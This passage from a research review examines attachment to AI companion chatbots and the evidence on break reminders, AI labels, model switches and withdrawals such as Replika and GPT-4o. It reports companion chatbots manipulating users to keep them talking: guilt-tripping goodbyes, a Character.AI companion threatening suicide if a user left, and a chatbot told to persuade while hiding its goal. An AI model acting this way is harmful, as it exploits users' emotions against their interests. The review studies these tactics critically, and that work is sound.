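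People therefore became sadder about leaving the warm versions while finding them less engaging. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which also occurs in addiction. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, one extra person would show this pattern.

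Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This timing makes it harder to tell how steadily attachment grew, but distress at an approaching loss is a reasonable sign of attachment. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness when conversations ended than those who didn't say goodbye.

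The warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. In the general population, four weeks of moderate contact with a warm model produced some attachment but had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

Access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, although participants noticed when the model had it. If children respond as adults did, this gives little reason to expect that turning off memory, as SB 1119 will do for children by default, would reduce attachment much on its own. Warm versions seemed more personalised even to people whose model had no memory of them.

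### What this means for switching models

The trial supports designing chatbots to be less relationship-seeking from the start. It is weaker evidence for switching someone to a cooler model later, because every participant kept one version throughout. Someone who loses a warm chatbot may miss it, and may judge the new model much more harshly than someone who had never used the warm one.

Attachment peaked at moderate warmth (λ = +0.5) and was lower at the warmest setting, where the model may have seemed excessive or false. So a provider that made a very warm companion only somewhat cooler could make users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, closer to the peak than to their own model's normal setting.

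People got used to the cool versions, and their ratings of how engaging they were rose by about 0.19 points per session. This is encouraging for a permanent change of model, but less so for ChatGPT's safety routing. As OpenAI described it in 2025, the routing switched models only for as long as the sensitive messages lasted, so a user who kept returning to the warm model would have little time to get used to the cooler one.

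Switching to a cooler model also doesn't change what people talk about. Participants who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, while the difference between warm and cool models was 2.7 points. The measure of reliance included wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions. If someone still confides in a cooler model every night, much of their reliance might therefore remain. A human contact or a different evening routine would address the nightly confiding more directly.

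A very cold model might also cause harm. Among participants who said goodbye to the coldest version in the trial, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other four versions. This is a reason to choose a model that is friendly but doesn't seek a relationship. OpenAI's safer models may already be closer to this kind of model than to the coldest version, since Keeman and Keeman found similar empathy scores for old and new models.

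*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update abruptly made it more distant, the person felt rejected and grieved, then stopped using it. One post can't show how often such changes lead people to grieve or to stop.

A larger experiment shows that warmth affects how often people come back. In December 2025, Li, Li and colleagues randomly gave 9,586 new users of the chatbot Agnes AI either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one (*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, 2026). The personas ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Over 18 days, people with the warm persona started 8% more sessions and exchanged 24% more rounds of messages.

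The effect was largest for people whose first message was social, such as a request for company or roleplay. Those given the warm persona started 49% more sessions after the first one than those given the neutral persona, which means the neutral persona cut return sessions by about a third.

That is good evidence that a provider can reduce repeat use by changing a chatbot's manner. A company whose income depends on use therefore has a reason to avoid such changes. But Li and colleagues did not measure attachment, and the average person had fewer than two sessions in the whole period. Someone who opens an app once or twice is easier to put off than someone who has planned their evenings around it for a year.

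### An AI label and a warning about purpose

AI reminders also have legal backing in Europe, where Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. The week before that requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested that kind of notice on 1,500 British adults.

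Each person gave their opinion on a policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, then gave their opinion again. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had instructions to persuade them without revealing that aim. The researchers varied only what people saw around the chat:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
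|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made no meaningful difference. It appeared on a card before the chat and in a banner during it, and 98% of those who saw it remembered it, though nearly 30% of those who saw no label also remembered seeing one. The label gave people very little new information, because at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

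Revealing the purpose cut the persuasive effect roughly in half. The card quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Participants who read it found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more. They did not leave sooner, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

The researchers also asked people how warmly they felt towards the chatbot, which was the experiment's closest measure of attachment. The plain label had no detectable effect on warmth, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 5 points out of 100 in either direction. This supports neither the hope that AI reminders will cool people's feelings nor the fear that they will intensify them. Revealing the chatbot's purpose, however, made people feel about 5 points colder towards it.

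These were short political conversations with a stranger, so the result doesn't show how a notice affects someone attached to a companion. It does suggest testing a better kind of notice, which could tell users that the app earns money when they stay longer, or that the character is instructed to act hurt when they leave. Users who know that a companion is artificial may not know either of these things.

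That notice would also tell attached users that someone designed the chatbot's affection to keep them talking, which could weaken the attachment or distress them as much as a sudden loss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly. A companion app could show the same notice hundreds of times.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

The product itself sometimes works against safeguards. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps responded to a goodbye. A language model held a short conversation with each app and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37% of goodbyes overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did.

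The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They paid 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie responded with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
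| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in roleplay | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The hint prompted the most messages, about 16 times as many as the plain goodbye, and curiosity explained much of its effect. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five replies, but enjoyment did not explain any of them.

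Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were going. Many were polite, and some reassured Jessie even though they had met her only 15 minutes earlier.

This is useful evidence for the rules in China and California against obstructing a user who wants to leave. A single sentence from the chatbot can keep someone talking, and replacing it with a plain farewell shortened sessions by about half a minute to a minute and a half in this experiment. That might add up if it happened several times a day, but De Freitas and colleagues did not track people's use outside the experiment.

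Manipulation may also drive some users away. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, and coercive and needy language caused the strongest reactions. Users who love their companion have more to lose than people who barely know it, and may feel guilty rather than annoyed.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that asked for constant reassurance and ended every message with another question. One woman had to keep promising her companion that she loved it.

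Several participants had trouble leaving. One Replika user reconsidered deleting the app after its farewell conversation. Another wanted to quit Kindroid but went back because the moving, talking characters seemed so lifelike. A third tried to end a relationship with a possessive Character.AI companion, which threatened to kill itself if she left. She did leave, but the experience made her afraid to try another AI relationship.

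General-purpose chatbots can do this too. When a student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied by asking whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked why it was worried. A break reminder that appears once in a long session has to counteract replies like this, which can come in any exchange.

Chen and Hiniker recruited people with experience of AI romance, some because they had posted about it publicly, so the study can't show how common these behaviours are. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so some people do get out. The interviews are most useful for showing what a safeguard has to overcome. Someone may read a reminder, agree with it, and still stay because leaving feels cruel.

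### The missing trial

There is no known randomised trial of break reminders, safety routing or alerts among users who are attached to a chatbot. Providers can test these features on their users without publishing the results, so an unpublished trial may exist.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published study of warnings inside a chat, but it did not randomly assign participants or include a group of people attached to chatbots. In the study, 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser tool that checked every reply for problems such as overconfidence, flattery or claims of human feeling. The tool hid its findings for a week, then showed them for a week.

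Almost everyone said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But participants asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after only 10.8% of visible warnings, compared with 8.7% of hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found 80% of the warnings about overconfidence helpful, but only 42% of those about the chatbot presenting itself as human, which is a poor sign for AI reminders because they make a similar point. Some people also trusted a reply more when no warning appeared, so problems the tool missed could do extra damage.

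Small obstacles can change how people use a chatbot. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six versions of a chatbot, each with an added obstacle, such as hiding each answer 15 seconds after showing it. All six versions made short writing tasks slower and harder, and made people feel that the text was more their own. The study looked at reliance on AI for writing, so it doesn't show whether similar obstacles would help someone who relies on a chatbot for love.

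A proper trial would have to start with people who are already attached to a chatbot, because researchers can't count on ordinary volunteers becoming attached during the study. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot as a daily task while others played word games. Four weeks after the study, 14 of 65 people in the companion group said they had continued the activity at all, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group.

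The trial could work like this:

1. A provider invites adults whose conversations have shown several signs of emotional reliance over at least a month. A questionnaire and a short interview then remove the false flags.
2. Chance assigns each person to one response for three months. One group gets the usual product, a second gets reminders based on total daily use, and a third moves to a friendlier but less relationship-seeking model for every conversation. A fourth could get the message-by-message routing that OpenAI introduced in 2025.
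3. A separate trial covers alerts, because they need a willing contact. Everyone names one, and chance decides whose contact hears about heavy use. All participants keep the normal protection for suicidal crises.
4. Researchers measure attachment before the trial, at three months, and again six months after the response ends. They also record visits per day, sleep, loneliness and time with other people.
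5. They ask about other chatbots, and keep following people who close their accounts. Otherwise, someone who moved to a less careful app would look like a success.

The measurement six months later matters most, because it would show whether any fall had lasted. Counting visits should help catch dependence that questionnaires miss, given what Milton and colleagues found. Researchers could also ask how much money each person would want to give up the chatbot for a week. Zhao and colleagues used a similar question to choose participants, and a drop in the amount would be a practical sign of weaker attachment.

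The trial would need a comparison group because some people stop by themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 about a year later. Of those, 108 (roughly 25%) no longer used chatbots. If a company had sent all 439 a reminder that had no effect, it could still have claimed a 25% success rate by counting the people who quit.

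Those figures also give a rough idea of the size of the trial. Suppose a reminder raised the share who stopped from 25% to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

If only 37% of participants answered the final survey, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, each group would have to start with about 3,400 people, or around 6,700 for two groups. A university would find it difficult to recruit that many. But OpenAI's estimate implies that 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users show heightened attachment, and the experiment would need only about 1 in 180 of them.

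Getting consent would be the hardest part of such an experiment. People who know that a study aims to make them less attached to a chatbot may refuse to join, and devoted users are the most likely to refuse. A provider could avoid this problem by making a change for randomly chosen accounts first and comparing them with the rest, as companies often do. But doing that secretly to people who may be fragile would be hard to justify, especially if the change removes a model they love.

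A smaller trial could first answer the question about switching. Researchers could repeat Kirk and colleagues' study with new volunteers, who would all talk to a moderately warm model for four weeks. The researchers would then randomly assign them to keep that model, switch to a cooler version overnight, or switch in small steps over a fortnight. Steering vectors make the gradual switch easy, because the researchers would only have to lower λ a little each day.

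## Older evidence on reminders and time limits in gambling, gaming and phone use

Gambling sites, games and phone apps used break messages and time limits long before chatbots did. Researchers have measured whether people stopped, how soon they came back and how much they spent, but few of the studies asked whether people wanted the activity any less afterwards.

### Pop-ups on gambling sites

In 2011 the Austrian gambling site win2day introduced a pop-up much like ChatGPT's break reminder. It appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour, showed players how many games they had played and let them choose whether to continue. In *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective*, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) compared 400,000 random sessions from before the pop-up was introduced with 400,000 from after. They reported that nine times as many gamblers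 stopped at 1,000 games after it was introduced.

In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) then tested a longer message, apparently on the same site. The message added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise with time, and that taking a break often helps.

| Message at 1,000 games | Sessions that got that far | Sessions that ended there | Share |
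|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,220 | 5 | 0.12% |
| Simple question (first study) | 4,205 | 45 | 1.07% |
| Simple question (2013) | 11,232 | 75 | 0.67% |
| Longer message (2013) | 11,878 | 169 | 1.42% |

The simple pop-up ended about one long session in 100. The better wording roughly doubled that effect but left more than 98% of long sessions running. The simple pop-up was also less effective in 2013 than in the first study. Players may have got used to it, but the samples could also have differed in other ways, since neither study assigned players at random.

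Neither study shows whether anyone gambled less over the following weeks. Of the 139 players who stopped at the longer message, 98 clicked past it in at least one other session. One researcher on the first study also worked for the gambling operator.

In *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021) report results that seem much more hopeful. They combined 18 papers and found that pop-ups changed gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Most of the studies were done in laboratories, where people often weren't risking their own money.

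The way the review measures effects also makes rare events look important. The odds of stopping in the first win2day study were about 9.1 times higher with the pop-up. The conversion that Auer and Griffiths use turns that into

ln(9.1) / 1.81 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations

That would normally be a very large effect, and Bjørseth and colleagues list the study among their five strongest results. Yet the pop-up failed to stop 99% of long sessions. The review is decent evidence that pop-ups have some effect, but weak evidence of how many people they help. Only two of its studies followed people up, for one and two weeks, and Bjørseth and colleagues found too few studies of problem gamblers to judge the effect on them.

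The best evidence on effects over several weeks comes from two randomised trials with 14,153 customers of two gambling sites, reported in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-Up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior* (2023). One group saw a pop-up after each hour of continuous play, showing their time, bets and losses, with buttons to continue or log out. Other groups saw tips on healthy gambling, a warning that their play had increased, or a fortnightly statement. A control group saw none of these.

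Over five to eight weeks, none of the messages significantly reduced the amount people bet, the time they spent or the number of bets they placed. Casino players who got the hourly pop-up bet 4.5% more than the control group, and sports bettors bet 2.1% more, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Those who got the warning bet 8.9% more (p = 0.02). The warning may have increased betting, but one such result among six comparisons could also be due to chance.

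The trials are less conclusive about heavy gamblers. Among the quarter of casino players who had bet the most, the hourly pop-up group bet 9.7% less than the control group, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. All participants had seen hourly pop-ups before the trials began, so the control group stopped seeing a familiar message. People who have never seen a pop-up might react more strongly to one.

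### Forced breaks and self-set limits

A forced break interrupts gambling without having to persuade the gambler to stop. The Norwegian operator Norsk Tipping already required a 90-second break after an hour of continuous gambling. For *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (2023), Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues randomly assigned 23,234 of its customers to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes for about five weeks.

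People who got longer breaks also stayed away longer after the break ended, and were more likely to log out. But an earlier analysis of the same experiment found no change in how much they bet when they returned. Most of the effect disappeared after the trial, when everyone went back to 90-second breaks. The remaining effect was mainly among people who had been through many of the long breaks.

Some evidence suggests that people compensate for forced breaks by gambling more afterwards. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* reports that 7,190 Norwegian players spent more in the 24 hours after a forced 90-second break than similar players who had not had one. The comparison is weak, because the other players had chosen to stop before reaching an hour of play, when the break was imposed, and were probably less keen to gamble. Hopfgartner and colleagues also cite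 a laboratory experiment with 141 students in which longer breaks increased cravings.

Reminders seem to work much better when they refer to a limit the person has already chosen. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 59 students set a spending limit before playing a virtual slot machine. About 90% of those who got a reminder kept to their limit, compared with 43% of those who got no reminder. The experiment was a single laboratory session, and everyone had to set a limit.

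Few people set a limit when it is optional. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024) reviewed 55 studies in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*. In one study of nearly 50,000 gamblers, only 1.31% used a voluntary limit. In another, messages encouraging people to set a limit raised the share who did so from 0.08% to 0.71%. In a third, such prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce their gambling.

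Some gamblers ban themselves from a site or casino. Riley and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which a seven-day ban reduced cravings but not gambling in the short term. A study of online poker players found that, a year after their bans had ended, those who had banned themselves generally spent less time and money than comparable players, but heavy gamblers who had chosen bans of less than three months spent just as much. If chatbot use is similar, a pause of a few days may be too short for the people who need it most.

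### China's limits on gaming

In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined seven billion hours of play in games built with the Unity software, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. On average, 0.77% of player profiles met that definition each week before the limits, and 0.88% afterwards.

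The researchers do not think the limits caused the increase, because heavy play rose by similar or greater amounts in many other countries. They also found no fall in heavy play after China tightened the rules in 2021.

The data did not include players' ages, which is a serious problem for a study of limits on children. The gaming company Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in Zendle and colleagues' data, and every one of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. A small rise in heavy play among adults would have hidden that drop. The share of minors may have been higher before the limits began, but probably not by enough to remove the problem.

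Most of the games also came from small companies. Tencent said it was complying with the rules, so children may have played its games less and moved to games from smaller companies that ignored the rules. Others may have borrowed an adult's account. The study shows that heavy play did not fall overall across these games, but it does not establish whether children played less.

A child who reaches California's coming daily limit on children's use of companion chatbots could continue with another company's chatbot. China also had a stronger age check than most chatbots do. Its gaming rules required players to register and log in under their real names, according to *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*.

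### Pauses and limits on phones

When people try to open an app they have chosen to use less, the phone app one sec first makes them wait briefly, shows a message and offers a way to cancel. In a six-week study of 280 users, people backed out of 36% of their attempts on average. By the end, they were trying to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57%, a figure that TIME mistakenly reported as the fall in attempts.

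These results are far better than those for gambling pop-ups, and they lasted for weeks. But the users had installed one sec themselves, presumably because they wanted to cut down, and the study had no comparison group. The app's maker, Frederik Riedel, was one of the researchers.

A separate online experiment with 500 people tested the app's three features using social media videos. The option to cancel worked best, and the short wait also helped. The message asking people to reflect had no effect.

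*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial of Wellspent, an app in which users choose their own limits. Thirty-five iPhone users received the app, while another 35 people carried on as usual. When Wellspent users stayed in an app for too long, a full-screen reminder appeared, but they could dismiss it and continue.

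Over the three-week study, average daily use of the app that people found most problematic fell from 77 to 46 minutes in the Wellspent group and rose from 59 to 63 minutes in the other group. After statistical adjustment, Mertens and colleagues estimated the reduction at about 29 minutes a day. Only 45 people supplied the screen-time figures for this comparison, and at least one of the researchers worked for Wellspent's maker.

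In a third of cases, people left the app within a minute of getting a reminder. But they got 19,522 reminders in the first week, or roughly 80 per person per day. A bug that repeated reminders after people had dismissed them probably caused some of these. A chatbot that interrupted people this often would be almost unusable.

The trial also shows that less use doesn't necessarily mean less dependence. Wellspent users became less likely to call their overall phone use problematic, but their scores for problematic social media use, which covers addiction-like symptoms, did not fall significantly compared with the other group's. The study may have been too small or too short to detect a change. Other research on such apps is little help, since *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Apps Designed to Reduce Mobile Phone Use* rated only one of 19 studies as methodologically strong.

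### What a better chatbot reminder might look like

ChatGPT's break reminder has little in common with the tools that worked best. It imposes no wait and has no clear button for stopping. A stop button would be easy to add but might achieve little on its own, since the hourly pop-up in Denmark had a log-out button and still made no clear difference.

One sec may have done better because it interrupts people as they open an app, before they have anything to break off. A reminder an hour into a conversation may appear while the user is waiting for an answer. A short pause when a companion app opens would also reach people who make many short visits.

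More personal wording could help a little. Bjørseth and colleagues noticed that messages about the player's own behaviour worked better than generic ones. A chatbot could replace the vague "You've been chatting a while" with "You wanted to stop at 11, and it's now 11:40", which would remind the user of a decision they had made. The reminder of that decision probably matters more than the precise detail, because the Danish pop-up gave people exact figures about their own play and still failed.

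A self-set limit seems most promising for people who already want to cut down, but hardly anyone will use it if it is hidden in the settings. A provider could instead ask every new user to choose a daily limit, as win2day does with time and money when people register. The provider could also set a default limit that users can change, but none of these studies compared default limits with self-set ones.

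### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a slot machine, a companion chatbot can console its users and be their main confidant. Someone who stops talking to it may be giving up their only conversation that day. They can also tell the companion about the reminder, and a clingy reply like those De Freitas and colleagues tested may undo the reminder's effect.

Gambling pop-ups are partly meant to break a trance-like state in which players lose track of time and money. Someone who looks up from a chat and finds that it is 3 a.m. may have been in a similar state. But if someone sets aside every evening for a companion chatbot and knows how long they have been talking, telling them the time gives them no new reason to stop.

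It may be easier to get a message across in a chatbot, because a chat window has much less competing for the user's attention than a gambling site. The Danish authority partly blames its results on gambling sites being crowded with information and built to hold attention. The chatbot itself could also suggest the break, and an attached user might listen to it more than to a pop-up, or might feel that the companion was sending them away. The gambling and phone studies don't show which is more likely, because none of their reminders came from something the user was emotionally attached to.

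People who gamble less usually lose less money, so a shorter session can be a benefit in itself. Spending an hour less with a chatbot helps if the person uses that hour to sleep or see a friend, but not if they spend it alone, waiting to log back in.

Forced breaks are also riskier with chatbots than with gambling. A 15-minute break from slots is unlikely to put anyone in danger, but a locked chatbot could cut someone off in the middle of a suicidal crisis. A provider would need to make an exception for emergencies. Dependent users might then learn that mentioning self-harm keeps the conversation open, which would make real emergencies harder to recognise.

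Chatbot users may be less likely than gamblers to switch to a substitute, however. One slot machine is much like another, and Riley and colleagues describe gamblers who went to casinos in neighbouring areas after a ban. A person devoted to one companion may not want a different one. But a user who has a text for restoring a persona, like those in Moore and colleagues' study, could try pasting it into another company's chatbot.

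## What happened when companions were changed or withdrawn

Chatbot companies have removed features, whole models and, for one age group, open-ended chat. Each removal is a natural experiment, because the company decides when the relationship changes and attached users have to respond. These experiments are rough, since nobody set up a comparison group and researchers have mostly studied what people posted online in the weeks that followed. The evidence is about users rather than the quality of a chatbot's replies, but it reveals little about users who didn't post.

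| Withdrawal | What the company removed | Who lost it | Notice | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic roleplay | All users | None | Replika restored it in March for people who had joined before 1 February |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The model | Most ChatGPT users | Removed as GPT-5 launched | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat | Under-18s | About a month | A two-hour daily cap came first |
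| GPT-4o, February 2026 | The model | ChatGPT users | About two weeks | The model stayed retired |
| Chinese services, around July 2026 | User-made companions | Users of several services | Varied | Some services gave users time to export their records |

### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes companions that had always flirted back and now answered, "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Users didn't know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide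 prevention hotlines.

De Freitas and colleagues found more signs of mourning and poor mental health in posts written after the change than in posts written before it. In a separate survey, 101 people from Replika's Reddit communities rated themselves as closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports how Replika users expected to feel about losing various things. They expected to be no more disappointed by losing their companion than by losing a favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and a pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more. These were predictions, but they fit what people wrote when the change came.

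Replika reversed the decision for its existing users seven weeks after the Italian order. The reversal probably relieved a lot of distress, but it also meant that no one could find out whether the users' attachment would have faded.

### Distress across 30 changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, the first removal of GPT-4o and Character.AI's limits on under-18s. Nineteen of the 30 changes had enough discussion on Reddit to measure how its tone shifted from 90 days before the change to 14 days after.

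Users expressed more anxiety, stress and suicidal feelings as soon as a change took effect, and their language about grief became more intense. Reactions were worse on most measures when a company removed something people had used to sustain the relationship, such as the model itself or romantic roleplay. They were also worse on several measures when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old chats.

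The researchers allowed for background trends by tracking Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. But their results describe whole communities, so a rise could mean that regular members felt worse, that members who already felt bad posted more, or that newcomers arrived to complain. The software scored posts by their wording and might misread an angry remark about a company "killing" a companion. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether anyone became less attached.

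Companies made half of the 30 changes for safety or to comply with rules, so the distress is partly a side effect of safeguards. Five changes, including ChatGPT's safety routing, restricted what users could discuss or roleplay. All five were safety measures, and none came with adequate warning.

Warning people before a companion is changed or withdrawn might help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people in advance that an immersive AI conversation would end reduced their sense of loss, especially among the more attached. But notice also gives a devoted user time to copy the companion and move it, which is a drawback if the provider wants to weaken the attachment.

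### GPT-4o, removed twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

OpenAI did little to soften the first removal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that the model was badly aligned and that they hoped it "dies soon". Users who already saw OpenAI as a threat to their companion could easily have taken both as proof that they were right.

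*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest over GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote that a companion called Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called the sudden removal a huge blow.

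Most of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. Of the 611 that fitted at least one, about two-thirds expressed attachment. The 27% figure therefore understates how common attachment was among people who explained themselves. It also can't be read as the share of GPT-4o's users who were attached to it.

Wu's study, from August 2026, is much larger. It covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Only 40% of the posts with enough text to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two reasons:

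| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its conversational style or the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

GPT-4o mini, a language model, sorted the posts. On a sample of 200, a person's labels for the reasons agreed moderately well with those from a panel of five models. Wu has not yet checked the sorting of users' demands in the same way, so the figures on demands are less certain.

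### Devotion or a consumer complaint?

People who campaign to save a model are acting on its behalf, which is part of being devoted to it. The campaign to save GPT-4o lasted for months, and accounts posted nearly ten times each on average. Attachment was the most common reason people gave, and some mourned the model as a dead friend. Campaigners showed little interest in ordinary consumer remedies. Only 1.1% of the posts that made a demand asked for compensation or another specific form of redress, and only 2.3% of all the analysed posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o.

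Complaints in ChatGPT's general Reddit community offer some support for this view. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 406 of the 1,332 complaints posted there in the week after GPT-5's release (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. The study compares this with an estimate that 1.8% of ChatGPT use involves such engagement. Emotional users were therefore heavily over-represented among the people complaining, even outside the campaign.

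Paying users also had good grounds to complain as consumers. They had paid for a service that let them choose a model, and OpenAI removed the one they wanted. Some had spent months learning how to work with it. The most common demand in Wu's data was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, which appeared in 46% of the posts that made demands. Calls to restore or keep access came second, at 42%. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model.

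Lai found another sign that the protest was about more than grief. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. The link with rights is partly expected, because complaining about a lost choice is close to claiming a right to choose. The lack of a clear link with grief is more informative, because if people had protested only out of devotion, anger about the lost choice would probably have gone together with grief.

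Many people probably had both motives. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that praised GPT-4o's personalised help also cited trust or a relationship. Someone who has written a novel with a chatbot every evening for a year may not be able to separate its usefulness from its companionship. Keeman and Keeman found similar empathy scores for old and new models, but complaints about quality could still be sincere, because users were judging a personality they knew well.

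Users' devotion to GPT-4o seems to have kept the campaign going, but less attached users could also object to suddenly losing a product they had paid for. OpenAI could have removed much of that objection with longer notice and a clear explanation, though the devoted users would still have wanted GPT-4o back.

### Why posts come from the most attached

All these studies draw on people who cared enough to post. Users who noticed the new model but didn't mind it had no reason to join a campaign, and those who felt relieved to be free of a companion might have left the forum altogether.

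A few people can also produce a lot of posts. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment implies 1.2 million such users a week, and Wu's 6,270 accounts would be only about one in 190 of them, even if every account belonged to such a user.

A decline in posting is just as hard to interpret. Posts under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement and then fell, though they had not stopped by the end of March. People may have become less attached, or they may have concluded that OpenAI would not reverse its decision. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that after GPT-5's release, users of companion forums wrote less about their relationships and more about model changes and technical methods. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less attached, since they may have been too busy repairing their companions to write about the relationships.

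### Rebuilding a companion elsewhere

Lai found few stories of people moving to another service, and suggests that many users thought their companion could exist only in GPT-4o. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, describes some members who grieved after the switch to GPT-5 and others who believed they had brought the same companion across. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, many of the 58 users in a study cited by Do and colleagues tried to recreate their companions on another platform.

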